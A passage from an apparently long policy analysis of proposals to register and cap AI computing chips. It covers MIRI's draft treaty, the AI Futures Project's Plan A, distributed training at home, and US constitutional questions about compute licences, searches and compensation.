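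The Canadian register was expensive, though. In 1995 the government expected fees to cover all but C$2 million of the cost. The country's auditor general put the net cost of licensing owners and registering guns at C$946 million by March 2005, much of it for computer systems. That is about C$133 for each of the 7.1 million rifles and shotguns on the register at the end. When Canada abolished the long-gun part in 2012, the money had already been spent, and the police expected abolition to save less than C$4 million a year.

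### How a chip register would work

Most proposals for a chip register start at the factory, so they don't rely on owners coming forward. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, proposed an early version in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced AI chips, and the chips already carried identifying numbers that were relatively hard to remove. The register would list each chip's number and owner, update the entry at every sale, and record which chips were damaged or retired. A government agency would probably run it, though an international body or an industry association could instead.

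For the eight-chip server in the tariff example, the chipmaker would register eight serial numbers, with the model and performance of each chip, and name the company that will build the server. When the Texas buyer takes delivery, the buyer and the seller would both confirm the transfer. If the seller could report it alone, a smuggler could assign the chips to a company that never received them. An inspector could later visit and compare the serial numbers with the entries. A number on the case is easy to fake, so a secret key inside the chip, like the one used in location checks, would identify the chip more reliably.

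Suppose that four years later the buyer sells the server to a dealer, who finds two dead chips and sells the other six separately. The dealer has to report what happened to all eight. Reporting the six sales is easy enough to enforce, because each new buyer wants a clean title. The dead chips have no new buyer, so a dishonest dealer could report working chips as scrap and send them abroad. A refundable deposit would help, as it does with bottles. If the chipmaker paid $1,000 per chip and the last owner could collect it from an approved recycler, the owner would have a reason to hand in dead chips, and the recycler could confirm that they were scrapped.

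A regulator would also want to know more than who owns the chips, because AI companies rent much of their computing power. The Asterisk proposal would therefore require developers with many chips to declare large training runs in advance and let inspectors check them afterwards. No country has built such a register. In the United States, the measure closest to becoming law is the chip-security amendment to the defence bill, which would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of exported chips.

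### AI chips are easier to register than guns, and gaming cards are harder

A gun register that starts with new guns takes decades to cover most guns, because old ones keep working. A register of AI chips would cover most computing power much sooner. If the total computing power of all AI chips doubled every year, which would be slow by recent standards, chips older than the register would account for half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. The government could therefore leave out chips already owned at first and still register most of the computing power fairly soon. It would deal with a limited number of companies, most of which already keep detailed equipment lists for their accountants and insurers.

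The cost would also be trivial for a $30,000 chip, since Canada's C$133 is a little under US$100, or about a third of 1% of the price. For a $549 RTX 5070 it would be close to 18%, and for an old second-hand card it could be more than half the price. A modern online register should be cheaper to run than Canada's, but it would have to track far more items. Companies shipped about 35 million desktop graphics cards worldwide in 2024, by the market researcher Jon Peddie's count, and about 250 million PCs. People put old cards in drawers, give them to relatives or throw them away, so within a few years much of the register would list machines that no longer worked or had changed owners.

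Leaving ordinary computers out also has a drawback, though a modest one for the largest models. Asterisk estimated that 10,000 MacBook Pros, worth $24 million, would need about a month to do the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but added that nobody could make such a setup work at the time. Methods for training across scattered machines have improved since then. Someone avoiding the register could also buy thousands of gaming cards, but an order of that size is hard to hide from distributors. Dealers could report bulk orders without recording every buyer of a single card.

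Guns and processors differ most in whether they can be traced after they are used to cause harm. Police can trace a gun found at a crime scene by its serial number, and much of the 1968 system exists for that purpose. A computer virus written with an AI model carries no trace of the chip that ran the model, which may be in another country. A chip register would therefore have to be useful before harm occurs, by showing officials where large amounts of computing power are accumulating. Listing individual gaming cards would add almost nothing to that information.

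## Proposals to cap how much computing power anyone may own

A register records who owns each chip but doesn't limit how many chips anyone may own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about AI for two decades, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would set such a limit. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a plan that would license buyers of AI chips and exempt home computers for now. Both groups want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking, because they believe it could kill everyone.

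### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would have to supervise every "covered chip cluster", which is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. That means a combined TPP (the measure used in the export rules) above 253,184, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job.

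This proposal would cap unsupervised computing power, so a company could still own a million chips if inspectors monitored the buildings that housed them. Somebody with 20 H100s at home could keep owning them, but would have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them over the internet. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified that it had been destroyed.

The treaty would also limit the total operations used in a training run. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations without telling the authorities. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to open its code and data to review, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Larger runs would be illegal unless officials made an exception, such as for medicine or self-driving cars. The limit for further training of existing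 models would be 10^23. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 38 times the limit for a new model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. They deliberately set the limit below the state of the art because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

The cap on clusters is meant to enforce the training limits where nobody is monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each limit, assuming that the chips work on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed. For each size, they give a date by which the authorities should have found such clusters.

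| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 | Time to 10^24 | Authorities find them by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The largest data centres come first in the timetable because they could be used to break the rules within hours and are the easiest to find. Most would keep operating in the same building under new monitoring, while officials would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips to secure sites. The timetable doesn't quite match the treaty's text, which gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster. Two years is probably more realistic for the smallest clusters.

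Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, so neither satellites nor electricity records would reveal them. Scher and colleagues rate four methods as very useful at this size: compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand over chips, sting operations and black-market monitoring. They admit that a cap of 16 would be hard to enforce, and that they chose it partly because a lower cap would be even harder.

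They nonetheless say the number might have to come down, perhaps to eight. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also used the figure eight. Its answer to the objection *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* begins with "Yes" and concedes that something would be lost if individuals couldn't own more than, say, eight unmonitored H100s. But according to the website, a limit that is too low holds back a few people's projects, while one that is too high means that everyone dies.

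If setting the cap too high by any amount is fatal, that reasoning supports a cap of one H100 just as well as a cap of eight, and then a cap on gaming cards. In practice, the draft's limit depends on what officials could enforce and what the public would tolerate, and both can change. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap immediately for 30 days, after which the change would lapse unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

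### How close a home user could get

Scher and colleagues expect little effect on hobbyists. Very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and nobody would reach the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. But their definition of an AI chip can include hardware designed for something else that works well for AI, and gaming cards fit that description. An RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285 and 24 gigabytes of memory, so the number that exceeds each limit is:

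253,184 ÷ 5,285 = 47.9, or 48 cards by performance

1,280 ÷ 24 = 53.3, or 54 cards by memory

The table repeats the calculation for other chips. It uses launch prices for the gaming cards and counts only the chips, not the computers around them.

| Chip | Number over the limit by performance | Number over the limit by memory | Price of the smaller number | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 17 | 17 | about $530,000 | 12 kW |
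| RTX 4090 | 48 | 54 | about $77,000 | 22 kW |
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 41 | about $76,000 | 22 kW |
| RTX 5070 | 129 | 107 | about $59,000 | 27 kW |

A home user could therefore exceed the cap with RTX 5090s for about a seventh of what the H100s would cost at launch prices, although shops often charge more. However, the cards would give off 22 kilowatts of heat, as much as 15 electric room heaters, and the owner would need about a dozen computers to hold them. A gamer with one RTX 5090 is at less than 3% of the limit. If the cap were eight H100-equivalents, 19 RTX 5090s would exceed it and would cost $38,000.

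The memory limit could affect some people much sooner. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with 512 gigabytes of memory shared between its CPU and graphics cores, for about $9,500. Enthusiasts link several together to run large AI models. Three have a total of 1,536 gigabytes, which is over the limit, although their combined arithmetic speed is only about 1% of what the treaty allows. Whether they would count depends on what "accelerator memory" means, and the draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex.

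The definition also applies regardless of who owns the chips. Read literally, it would treat 38 students' RTX 5090s in the same hall of residence as a covered cluster, along with the 40 gaming PCs in an internet café. Scher and colleagues surely don't intend this. An exception for separately owned machines would fix the problem for the students, but it would also exempt a group of people who agreed to buy 16 H100s each and put them in one basement.

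### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Its authors call it "Plan A" because they recommend it rather than predict it. According to Timewell, they put it online on 9 July 2026 and were still revising it in September. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that the authors give it or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

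The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote some sections of the proposal but isn't a listed co-author, sets out its chip rules in the essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Factories that make AI chips, customers who buy them and data centres that house them would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres that train models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of each run, and be able to prove that they were running the code they had declared. Eventually the chips would carry software that let either the United States or China stop them at any time.

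Plan A has no equivalent of MIRI's 16-chip allowance, because it regulates AI chips by type and at every sale. For chips already in circulation, it relies on them being concentrated in a few places. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander adds that officials could trace the rest through customer records, and gives the plan's estimate that they would find 98.5% of existing chips.

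The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, so the missing 1.5% would have been about 225,000, more than twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2023. Plan A can accept such a gap because the supervised projects would have vastly more chips and would stay ahead of anyone working in secret. Scher and colleagues reject this relative measure. They think the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because a hidden project doesn't have to win a race to build something lethal.

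Phones, laptops and gaming PCs would stay outside Plan A's rules at first. The plan estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, working together. If production of consumer hardware seemed on course to roughly double, governments would cap the number of ordinary chips and let companies trade permits for them, require new designs that can't train AI, or do both. If they did both, the redesigned chips would be exempt from the cap. Alexander says production would double by the mid-2030s at its current growth rate, which implies growth of about 8% a year. If an AI-driven boom raised growth to 30%, doubling would take a little over two and a half years.

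Neither proposal would stop people from running models they have already downloaded. A chip cluster just under MIRI's memory limit can hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, which is as large as most of the biggest open models. Scher and colleagues accepted this because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to do much towards building superintelligence. They warned that delay would make the problem worse, and it has. Alexander writes that the US government temporarily banned a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable, for fear that hackers and terrorists would use it, and that models anyone can download were 6 to 12 months from matching it. Plan A would stop companies from training new downloadable models after 2030, but it wouldn't involve searching anyone's computer for old ones.

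### Splitting a training run between houses

Leaving home computers alone is safe only if their owners can't combine them to train something dangerous. Alexander says the economics of combining them are "punishing", because small chips have too little memory and slow connections. The largest successful training run spread over several sites had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used AI chips in data centres, not home computers.

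Published details of such runs allow a rough estimate of the computing they used, because training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). In late 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 operations. It used up to 14 groups of eight H100s on three continents. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion weights, was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Both runs are far below the 10^26 operations that frontier models began to pass in early 2025, but the first is six times the level at which the treaty would require a developer to get approval, and the second is almost half the level at which training would become a crime.

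Each group in the INTELLECT-1 run had half as many chips as the treaty allows without supervision. An inspector visiting any one group would have found nothing wrong, but together the groups would have been a covered cluster because they worked on the same job.

The memory limit is meant to make this harder. Groups that seldom share results can use ordinary internet connections, but only if each group can hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per weight, 1,280 gigabytes is enough for 80 billion weights. Covenant-72B would have needed 1,152 gigabytes, so it would just have fit. Groups would have to split any model with more than 80 billion weights between them, and home connections are far too slow for that. Halving the cap to eight H100-equivalents would reduce the largest model each group could hold to 40 billion weights.

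Thirteen people could each put 37 RTX 5090s in a house, one card fewer than the cap allows, and link the houses over the internet. Their 481 cards would have the peak arithmetic of about 204 H100s. If the slow links wasted half of that, the group would reach 10^24 operations in about 115 days. The cards would cost a little under $1 million at launch prices. Under the treaty, governments would make only "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and two RTX 5090s are below that, so patient buyers could collect the cards in pairs. They would still need to keep the project secret for months, and any of the 13 could report the others.

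People who own a single gaming card are in a much weaker position. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, which can hold only about 2 billion weights during training, so they would have to split even a modest model between houses from the start. Hijacking strangers' machines wouldn't help much. If about seven billion phones and computers are in use worldwide, Plan A's 5% to 10% means 350 to 700 million machines. The largest known networks of hijacked computers have had tens of millions at most. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might just be able to enlist enough machines, but not in secret.

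The percentage is slightly misleading because it counts a cheap phone and an RTX 5090 as one device each. Anyone who wanted to train a large model on consumer hardware would buy hundreds of thousands of gaming cards, not phones. The cards would need a warehouse and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors looking for data centres would have a fair chance of finding them.

Plan A's estimate seems right about secret frontier models, and the treaty is also right that a few hundred consumer cards could do training it would forbid. The two are concerned with amounts of training that differ by at least a factor of a hundred. Ordinary computers can be left alone for years if a model trained with 10^24 operations is harmless, but if it isn't, a dozen or so committed people could already get around the cap.

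### Better algorithms and a shrinking cap

The gap would widen as researchers found more efficient ways to train. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the cap would have to shrink at the same rate to keep the same ability two years out of an unsupervised owner's reach:

cap after t years = 16 ÷ 3^t

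| Years from the start | Cap in H100-equivalents | Same cap in RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 38 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

One gaming card would be at the limit after about three years and four months. If only the hardware improved, at the 11% annual rate of Nvidia's recent top gaming cards, a single card would take about 35 years to reach 16 H100-equivalents. The long-term threat to the exemption for home computers therefore comes mainly from published research rather than faster cards.

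A steady threefold fall is probably too pessimistic for small machines. Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from changes that help more as training runs get larger, especially the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. They found that progress for small models had been much slower than the usual figure suggests. But progress can also come in jumps. According to the 2024 estimate, the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of progress at the average rate, and a regulator would have little warning of another such jump.

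MIRI's proposed treaty would forbid research that makes general AI much cheaper to train, as well as research on methods for training outside monitored buildings and on more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from publishing or teaching the prohibited research, and inspectors would interview researchers in neighbouring fields. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part of their plan but see no way around it. Without it, they expect consumer computers to become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers, and they think such monitoring would be wrong even if it worked.

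Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and would require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that no single company or country could pull far ahead. This would spread power more widely, but it would also give every owner of a gaming PC the most efficient known methods. Plan A would limit how fast companies improve their algorithms, but its trigger for regulating consumer chips, as Alexander describes it, is a quantity of hardware. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the operations needed for a model halve in less than eight months, which has the same effect as doubling the number of machines.

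Plan A could reply that the best models would keep improving too. A model trained in a garage in 2033 that was as good as the best of 2026 would face supervised models that were much more capable and working on defence. That is reassuring about most kinds of hacking, but less so about biological weapons, which Scher and colleagues give as a case where attack may stay easier than defence however good the defenders' models are.

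### The comparison with controlled medicines

Critics of Plan A called it Orwellian and a "global panopticon". Alexander responds by comparing it to the regulation of other dangerous products. In the United States, factories that make addictive medicines such as Xanax must register with the government and submit to inspections. Pharmacies must do the same, show that they are secure against theft, and enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. Doctors and patients find the system maddening, and it sometimes leads to shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and most people who don't make or take such drugs never notice the rules. Chip factories should be easier to regulate, since there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

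Alexander expects similar rules to raise chip prices by a few percent. If computing gets 30% cheaper every year, a 5% increase sets buyers back by about seven weeks. He estimates that the chip industry, now about as heavily regulated as the average American industry, would become more regulated than 95% of them. He accepts that this is a real drawback, along with a temporary tax on consumer hardware and the ban on new downloadable models. But he objects that critics warn of dictatorship without first measuring how much regulation the rules would add.

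He also points out that Americans already live with a good deal of surveillance. Banks report suspicious payments, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user's violent chats months before that user killed eight people in Canada. The January 2026 rules on selling chips to China already require identity checks on the buyers' customers and tests by an outside laboratory, and Plan A's critics seem not to have objected.

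That last example is weaker than it looks because the January rules apply only to exports. Plan A would extend that kind of scrutiny to domestic buyers of AI chips, and its critics dislike that part.

The medicines are a better comparison, but they don't all support the same conclusion. Alexander contrasts the dull regulation of Xanax with the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids, street searches and drug cartels. Both drugs come under the same American statute. Enforcement is mild for Xanax largely because most people who want it can get a prescription, and harsh for cocaine because almost everyone who wants it has to buy it illegally. Enforcement of chip rules would probably be mild, as with Xanax, while the only buyers were a few dozen large companies that had every reason to register. It could become harsh, as with cocaine, if many people wanted unsupervised computing power and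 had no lawful way to get it. MIRI's list of methods for finding small clusters already resembles drug enforcement, since it includes stings and black-market monitoring.

Chips also differ from medicines because a chip's danger depends on its program. A medicine does much the same thing in every patient, so a pharmacist can check a prescription without learning about the rest of the patient's life, but inspectors who verify what a data centre is running may learn about its customers' work. A switch that let two governments disable chips already in use would also have no equivalent in pharmacy.

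Alexander tells laptop owners not to worry, because an H100 costs $40,000 and anything cheaper can't contain a chip of that type. This is correct for today's proposal, but price is a poor guide to how powerful a machine is. An RTX 5090 has 42% of an H100's peak arithmetic speed at about a twentieth of the price. If Plan A's consumer rules ever came into force, Alexander says, people would pay a tax on ordinary chips but would not need a licence. He thinks manufacturers would more likely redesign the chips to avoid the tax. The redesign would have to stop AI training without making games run worse, and the known methods either fail to block some training or slow the card down for everything.

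The critics' best argument may be about who would decide when consumer production is on course to double and whether a new chip is safe enough to exempt. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan leaves too much to raw bargaining between the United States and China. A real agreement narrows what the parties can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes was supposed to do. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on downloadable models, and drop the duty to publish research, which was supposed to balance them.

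### Where the proposals stand

Both groups describe their plans as preparation for a time when governments are more frightened. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as tracking where AI chips are and setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing. Alexander notes that even in Plan A's scenario, governments don't take the idea seriously until 2028 or 2029.

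In December 2026, the chip measure in Congress closest to becoming law was the chip-security amendment to the defence bill, which does not limit what anyone in the United States may own.

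## What constitutions and right-to-compute laws would allow

Suppose Congress enacted MIRI's cap as an ordinary statute. Nobody could own more than 16 H100-equivalents without a federal licence. Applicants would give their name, address and intended use, and licence holders would report each month how many operations their chips had done. Anyone over the limit when the law took effect would have 180 days to get a licence or dispose of the excess. Likely challengers include a hobbyist with 40 RTX 5090s, an artist who generates films on 20 H100s, and a cloud company that has promised its customers privacy.

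The success of a constitutional challenge to a compute law depends mostly on how closely a court examines the law. Under rational-basis review, which applies to ordinary economic rules, judges ask only whether lawmakers could have had a sensible reason. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court used this standard to uphold an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from putting a customer's old lenses into new frames without a prescription. A compute licence would pass easily. Intermediate scrutiny, which courts apply to laws that restrict speech as a side effect, requires an important public interest and a restriction that doesn't go much further than it needs to. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it, and most laws fail. Challengers therefore need to invoke a constitutional right that triggers one of the two stricter standards.

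### Power over commerce

Congress can act only under powers the Constitution gives it, and here it would rely on its power over interstate commerce, which has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity. Congress then rewrote the ban to cover only guns that had moved in interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress forbid Californians to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use because home-grown plants could affect the national market.

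A processor designed in California, made in Taiwan and sold in Texas falls more clearly under Congress's commerce power than a home-grown plant does. To be safe, Congress could limit the licence to chips that had crossed a state or national border, which would still cover almost all of them. The courts could narrow that power, though. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 11/30/2026* (2026) lists a petition about Congress's commerce power over gun possession among the cases for the justices' conference on 4 December.

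Federal officials would have to run the scheme themselves. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't order local police to carry out background checks on gun buyers. Congress would also need to spell out the limit in the statute, or the rule could fail in court as the broadcast flag did.

MIRI proposes a treaty, which could give Congress some extra power to legislate. The Court held in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) that Congress may pass laws to carry out a treaty even where it might otherwise lack the power to do so. But a treaty doesn't remove anybody's constitutional rights, as the lead opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) explained.

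### Code as speech

Programmers have argued since the 1990s that code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and three federal appeals courts considered the argument around 2000. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 two of three judges on the Ninth Circuit sided with him. The majority reasoned that people can read source code, the form in which programmers write, and that cryptographers used it to exchange and test ideas. The dissenting judge considered it a tool for building encryption machines. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so the ruling isn't binding.

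Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same rules in Ohio. A lower court had found source code too functional to count as protected speech. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in 2000. Chief Judge Martin compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes machines do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

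In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a publisher had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech when one programmer writes it for another to read, but said that instructions to a computer are never protected. It upheld the ban on distributing the program because the law targeted what the program did.

These cases protect less code than the common summary, "code is speech", suggests. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026), writing for the Third Circuit, re-examined all three and set a stricter test. New Jersey makes it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. The company Defense Distributed argued that the First Amendment covers all code. Krause replied that the challenger must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas.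 Under this test, a court should consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what, if anything, it expresses.

Krause also rejected the comparison with a musical score, because a score has no purely functional use. Nobody has a free-speech right to rob a bank, even if doing so teaches someone else how. The company lost because its complaint barely described its files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nonetheless concluded that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, because it confirmed that some code qualifies for free-speech protection.

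Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates must show any further sign of expressiveness. The justices told New Jersey to respond, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket (Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). The Court had not yet said whether it would hear the case.

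### A limit on machines

All of these disputes were about publishing code, which the compute licence wouldn't restrict. The hobbyist could still post AI software publicly, but under *Corley*, running it on 40 graphics cards counts as instructing a machine, not as speech.

The artist has a better argument, because the films are clearly expression even if the computation used to make them isn't. *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, sets out both sides. Supporters of a cap would say that it targets computation and affects artists only incidentally, much as a noise limit affects musicians. Opponents would answer that producing text, pictures and music is a main use of generative AI, so a cap on computing restricts expression directly.

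Two Supreme Court cases suggest which limits on computers the First Amendment might allow. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used, but exempted the first $100,000 worth, so only a few large papers paid. The Court struck down the tax in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) because it singled out the press. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close an adult bookshop where prostitution was going on. The closure stopped the shop from selling books, but the First Amendment didn't apply because the state was punishing conduct that had nothing to do with books.

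Chips are less closely tied to speech than newspaper ink is, since their owners also use them to design drugs and detect fraud, but they are more closely tied to it than prostitution is. A court would therefore probably assume that the First Amendment applies and use intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court did that in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). It gave considerable weight to Congress's judgement about national security and upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Sixth Circuit did much the same with a device in *Yoder v. Bowen* (2025), when it upheld a Michigan law that stopped a company from using drones to find deer that hunters had shot and posting the deer's locations online. One judge wrote separately to question how the court had treated gathering information for later speech.

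With a cap of 16 H100s, the government could point to a specific danger and to how few artists the law affected. If it lowered the cap to one gaming card, it would have to cite the same danger to justify burdening millions of people, many of whom use their cards to make videos or music. It would then be much harder to argue that the law goes no further than necessary.

Poor drafting could also lead courts to strike down the licence requirement. Courts would apply strict scrutiny if officials could refuse a licence because they disliked the films the artist meant to make. Vague standards are risky too. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Court struck down a rule that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks more or less at will. A compute law should list the grounds for refusal and set a deadline for the decision.

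MIRI's proposed ban on publishing certain AI research would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than its cap on chips, because it restricts ideas directly. In the nearest precedent, from 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it.

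### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a rule that made farmers hand over part of their raisin crop, the Supreme Court held that this protection covers movable goods as well as land. If the government took and kept the hobbyist's three surplus cards, it would almost certainly have to pay for them.

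The licence law instead lets owners sell the excess, and courts have usually refused compensation for bans of that kind. In 2018 New Jersey gave owners of gun magazines holding more than ten rounds 180 days to sell, alter or surrender them. The Third Circuit found this wasn't a taking, because owners could sell the magazines or modify them and keep using them. The hobbyist would sell three cards, worth about $6,000 at launch prices, and keep 37.

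Larger owners could lose more. A private university with 64 H100s and no licence would have to sell 48 of them, worth $1.44 million at $30,000 each. If everyone over the limit sold at once and prices fell by 40%, the university would lose $576,000 on the sale. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts weigh the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when buying, and the nature of the government's action. The *Penn Central* opinion cites laws that reduced the value of land by 75% or more without payment. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court required payment when a rule leaves land with no economic value, but it added that owners of movable goods should expect that new rules might make those goods worthless.

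It is harder to predict how courts would treat an order to destroy chips. In 2019 the government made people destroy or hand over bump stocks, attachments that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. A federal appeals court refused compensation in 2021, reasoning that Congress had already banned machine guns and that buyers had always run the risk that officials would classify bump stocks as machine guns. People who bought graphics cards in 2025 did not run a comparable risk.

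MIRI's own version would let owners retain ownership of their chips but require them to move the hardware to a monitored building. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a rule requiring farms to admit union organisers was a taking, but it made an exception for reasonable inspections required as a condition of a licence. The government should therefore be able to inspect chips without compensating owners, but it might have to pay them if it forced them to give up physical custody. Congress could avoid this dispute by offering to buy the excess chips, which would cost $30 billion for one million H100s.

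### Searches and monitoring

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, which generally means that police need a warrant to search a home. A thermal camera in the street might detect the heat from the hobbyist's cards. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents had used such a camera to find the lamps a man was using to grow marijuana at home, and the Supreme Court ruled that they had needed a warrant. Officials could also look at electricity records. A federal appeals court held in 2018 that a city's collection of smart-meter readings every 15 minutes was a search, but a reasonable one. The court's reasons included that the city wasn't looking for crimes, which a programme meant to find illegal chips couldn't claim.

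Businesses have less protection. Inspectors can sometimes enter a "closely regulated" business without a warrant. But when the Court considered hotels in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Congress would be wise to let a data centre ask a judge to review an inspector's demand for records before it has to comply.

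The main issue for a cloud company is what it would have to tell the government about its customers. In *Compute Monitoring*, a Harvard law journal article, Lu (2025) distinguishes measurements of compute use from the data itself. People generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for facts they give a company in the ordinary course of business. The Supreme Court applied that rule to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), and Lu expects courts to treat customer names, payments and amounts of compute the same way.

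Lu thinks customers would probably keep their protection for encrypted training data and models. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for a mobile phone's location records, although the phone company already held them. Customers who encrypt their data have done more to keep it private than someone who carries a phone. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted in memory while the machine works on it, so the provider's staff can't read it.

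The law professor Orin Kerr took the opposite view in 2001, arguing that encryption is like writing in a foreign language and that investigators who work out its meaning haven't conducted a search. Lu replies that a translator can learn a language but nobody can guess a modern key. Lu's argument fits the Court's recent cases better, but the Court hasn't ruled on encryption itself.

A company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons isn't bound by the Fourth Amendment. If the law forces it to search, it may become an agent of the government, and the amendment then applies. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the court found that Google wasn't a government agent because federal law required it to report child abuse images it found but not to look for them. A compute law could safely require cloud companies to report dangerous training they happened to know about, but a duty to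 look for it would be much more vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge.

Reporting duties also raise a free-speech problem, because the First Amendment limits what the government can make people say. Courts readily accept orders to disclose plain facts, such as the length of a training run. Lu expects more resistance if a company has to judge whether a customer's model could be used for cyberattacks, because that judgment is closer to an opinion. Lu thinks an order to build a tool for decrypting customers' data would be even harder to defend, because it would make companies contradict their own privacy promises. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before a court settled the matter. The argument looks weaker since Krause's decision, a few months after Lu's article, because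 a cloud company in the Third Circuit would now have to show that the decryption code expresses something.

A count of operations is therefore the safest information for the government to demand. It can show that a customer ran a very large job, but not what the job was for.

### Why computers aren't "arms"

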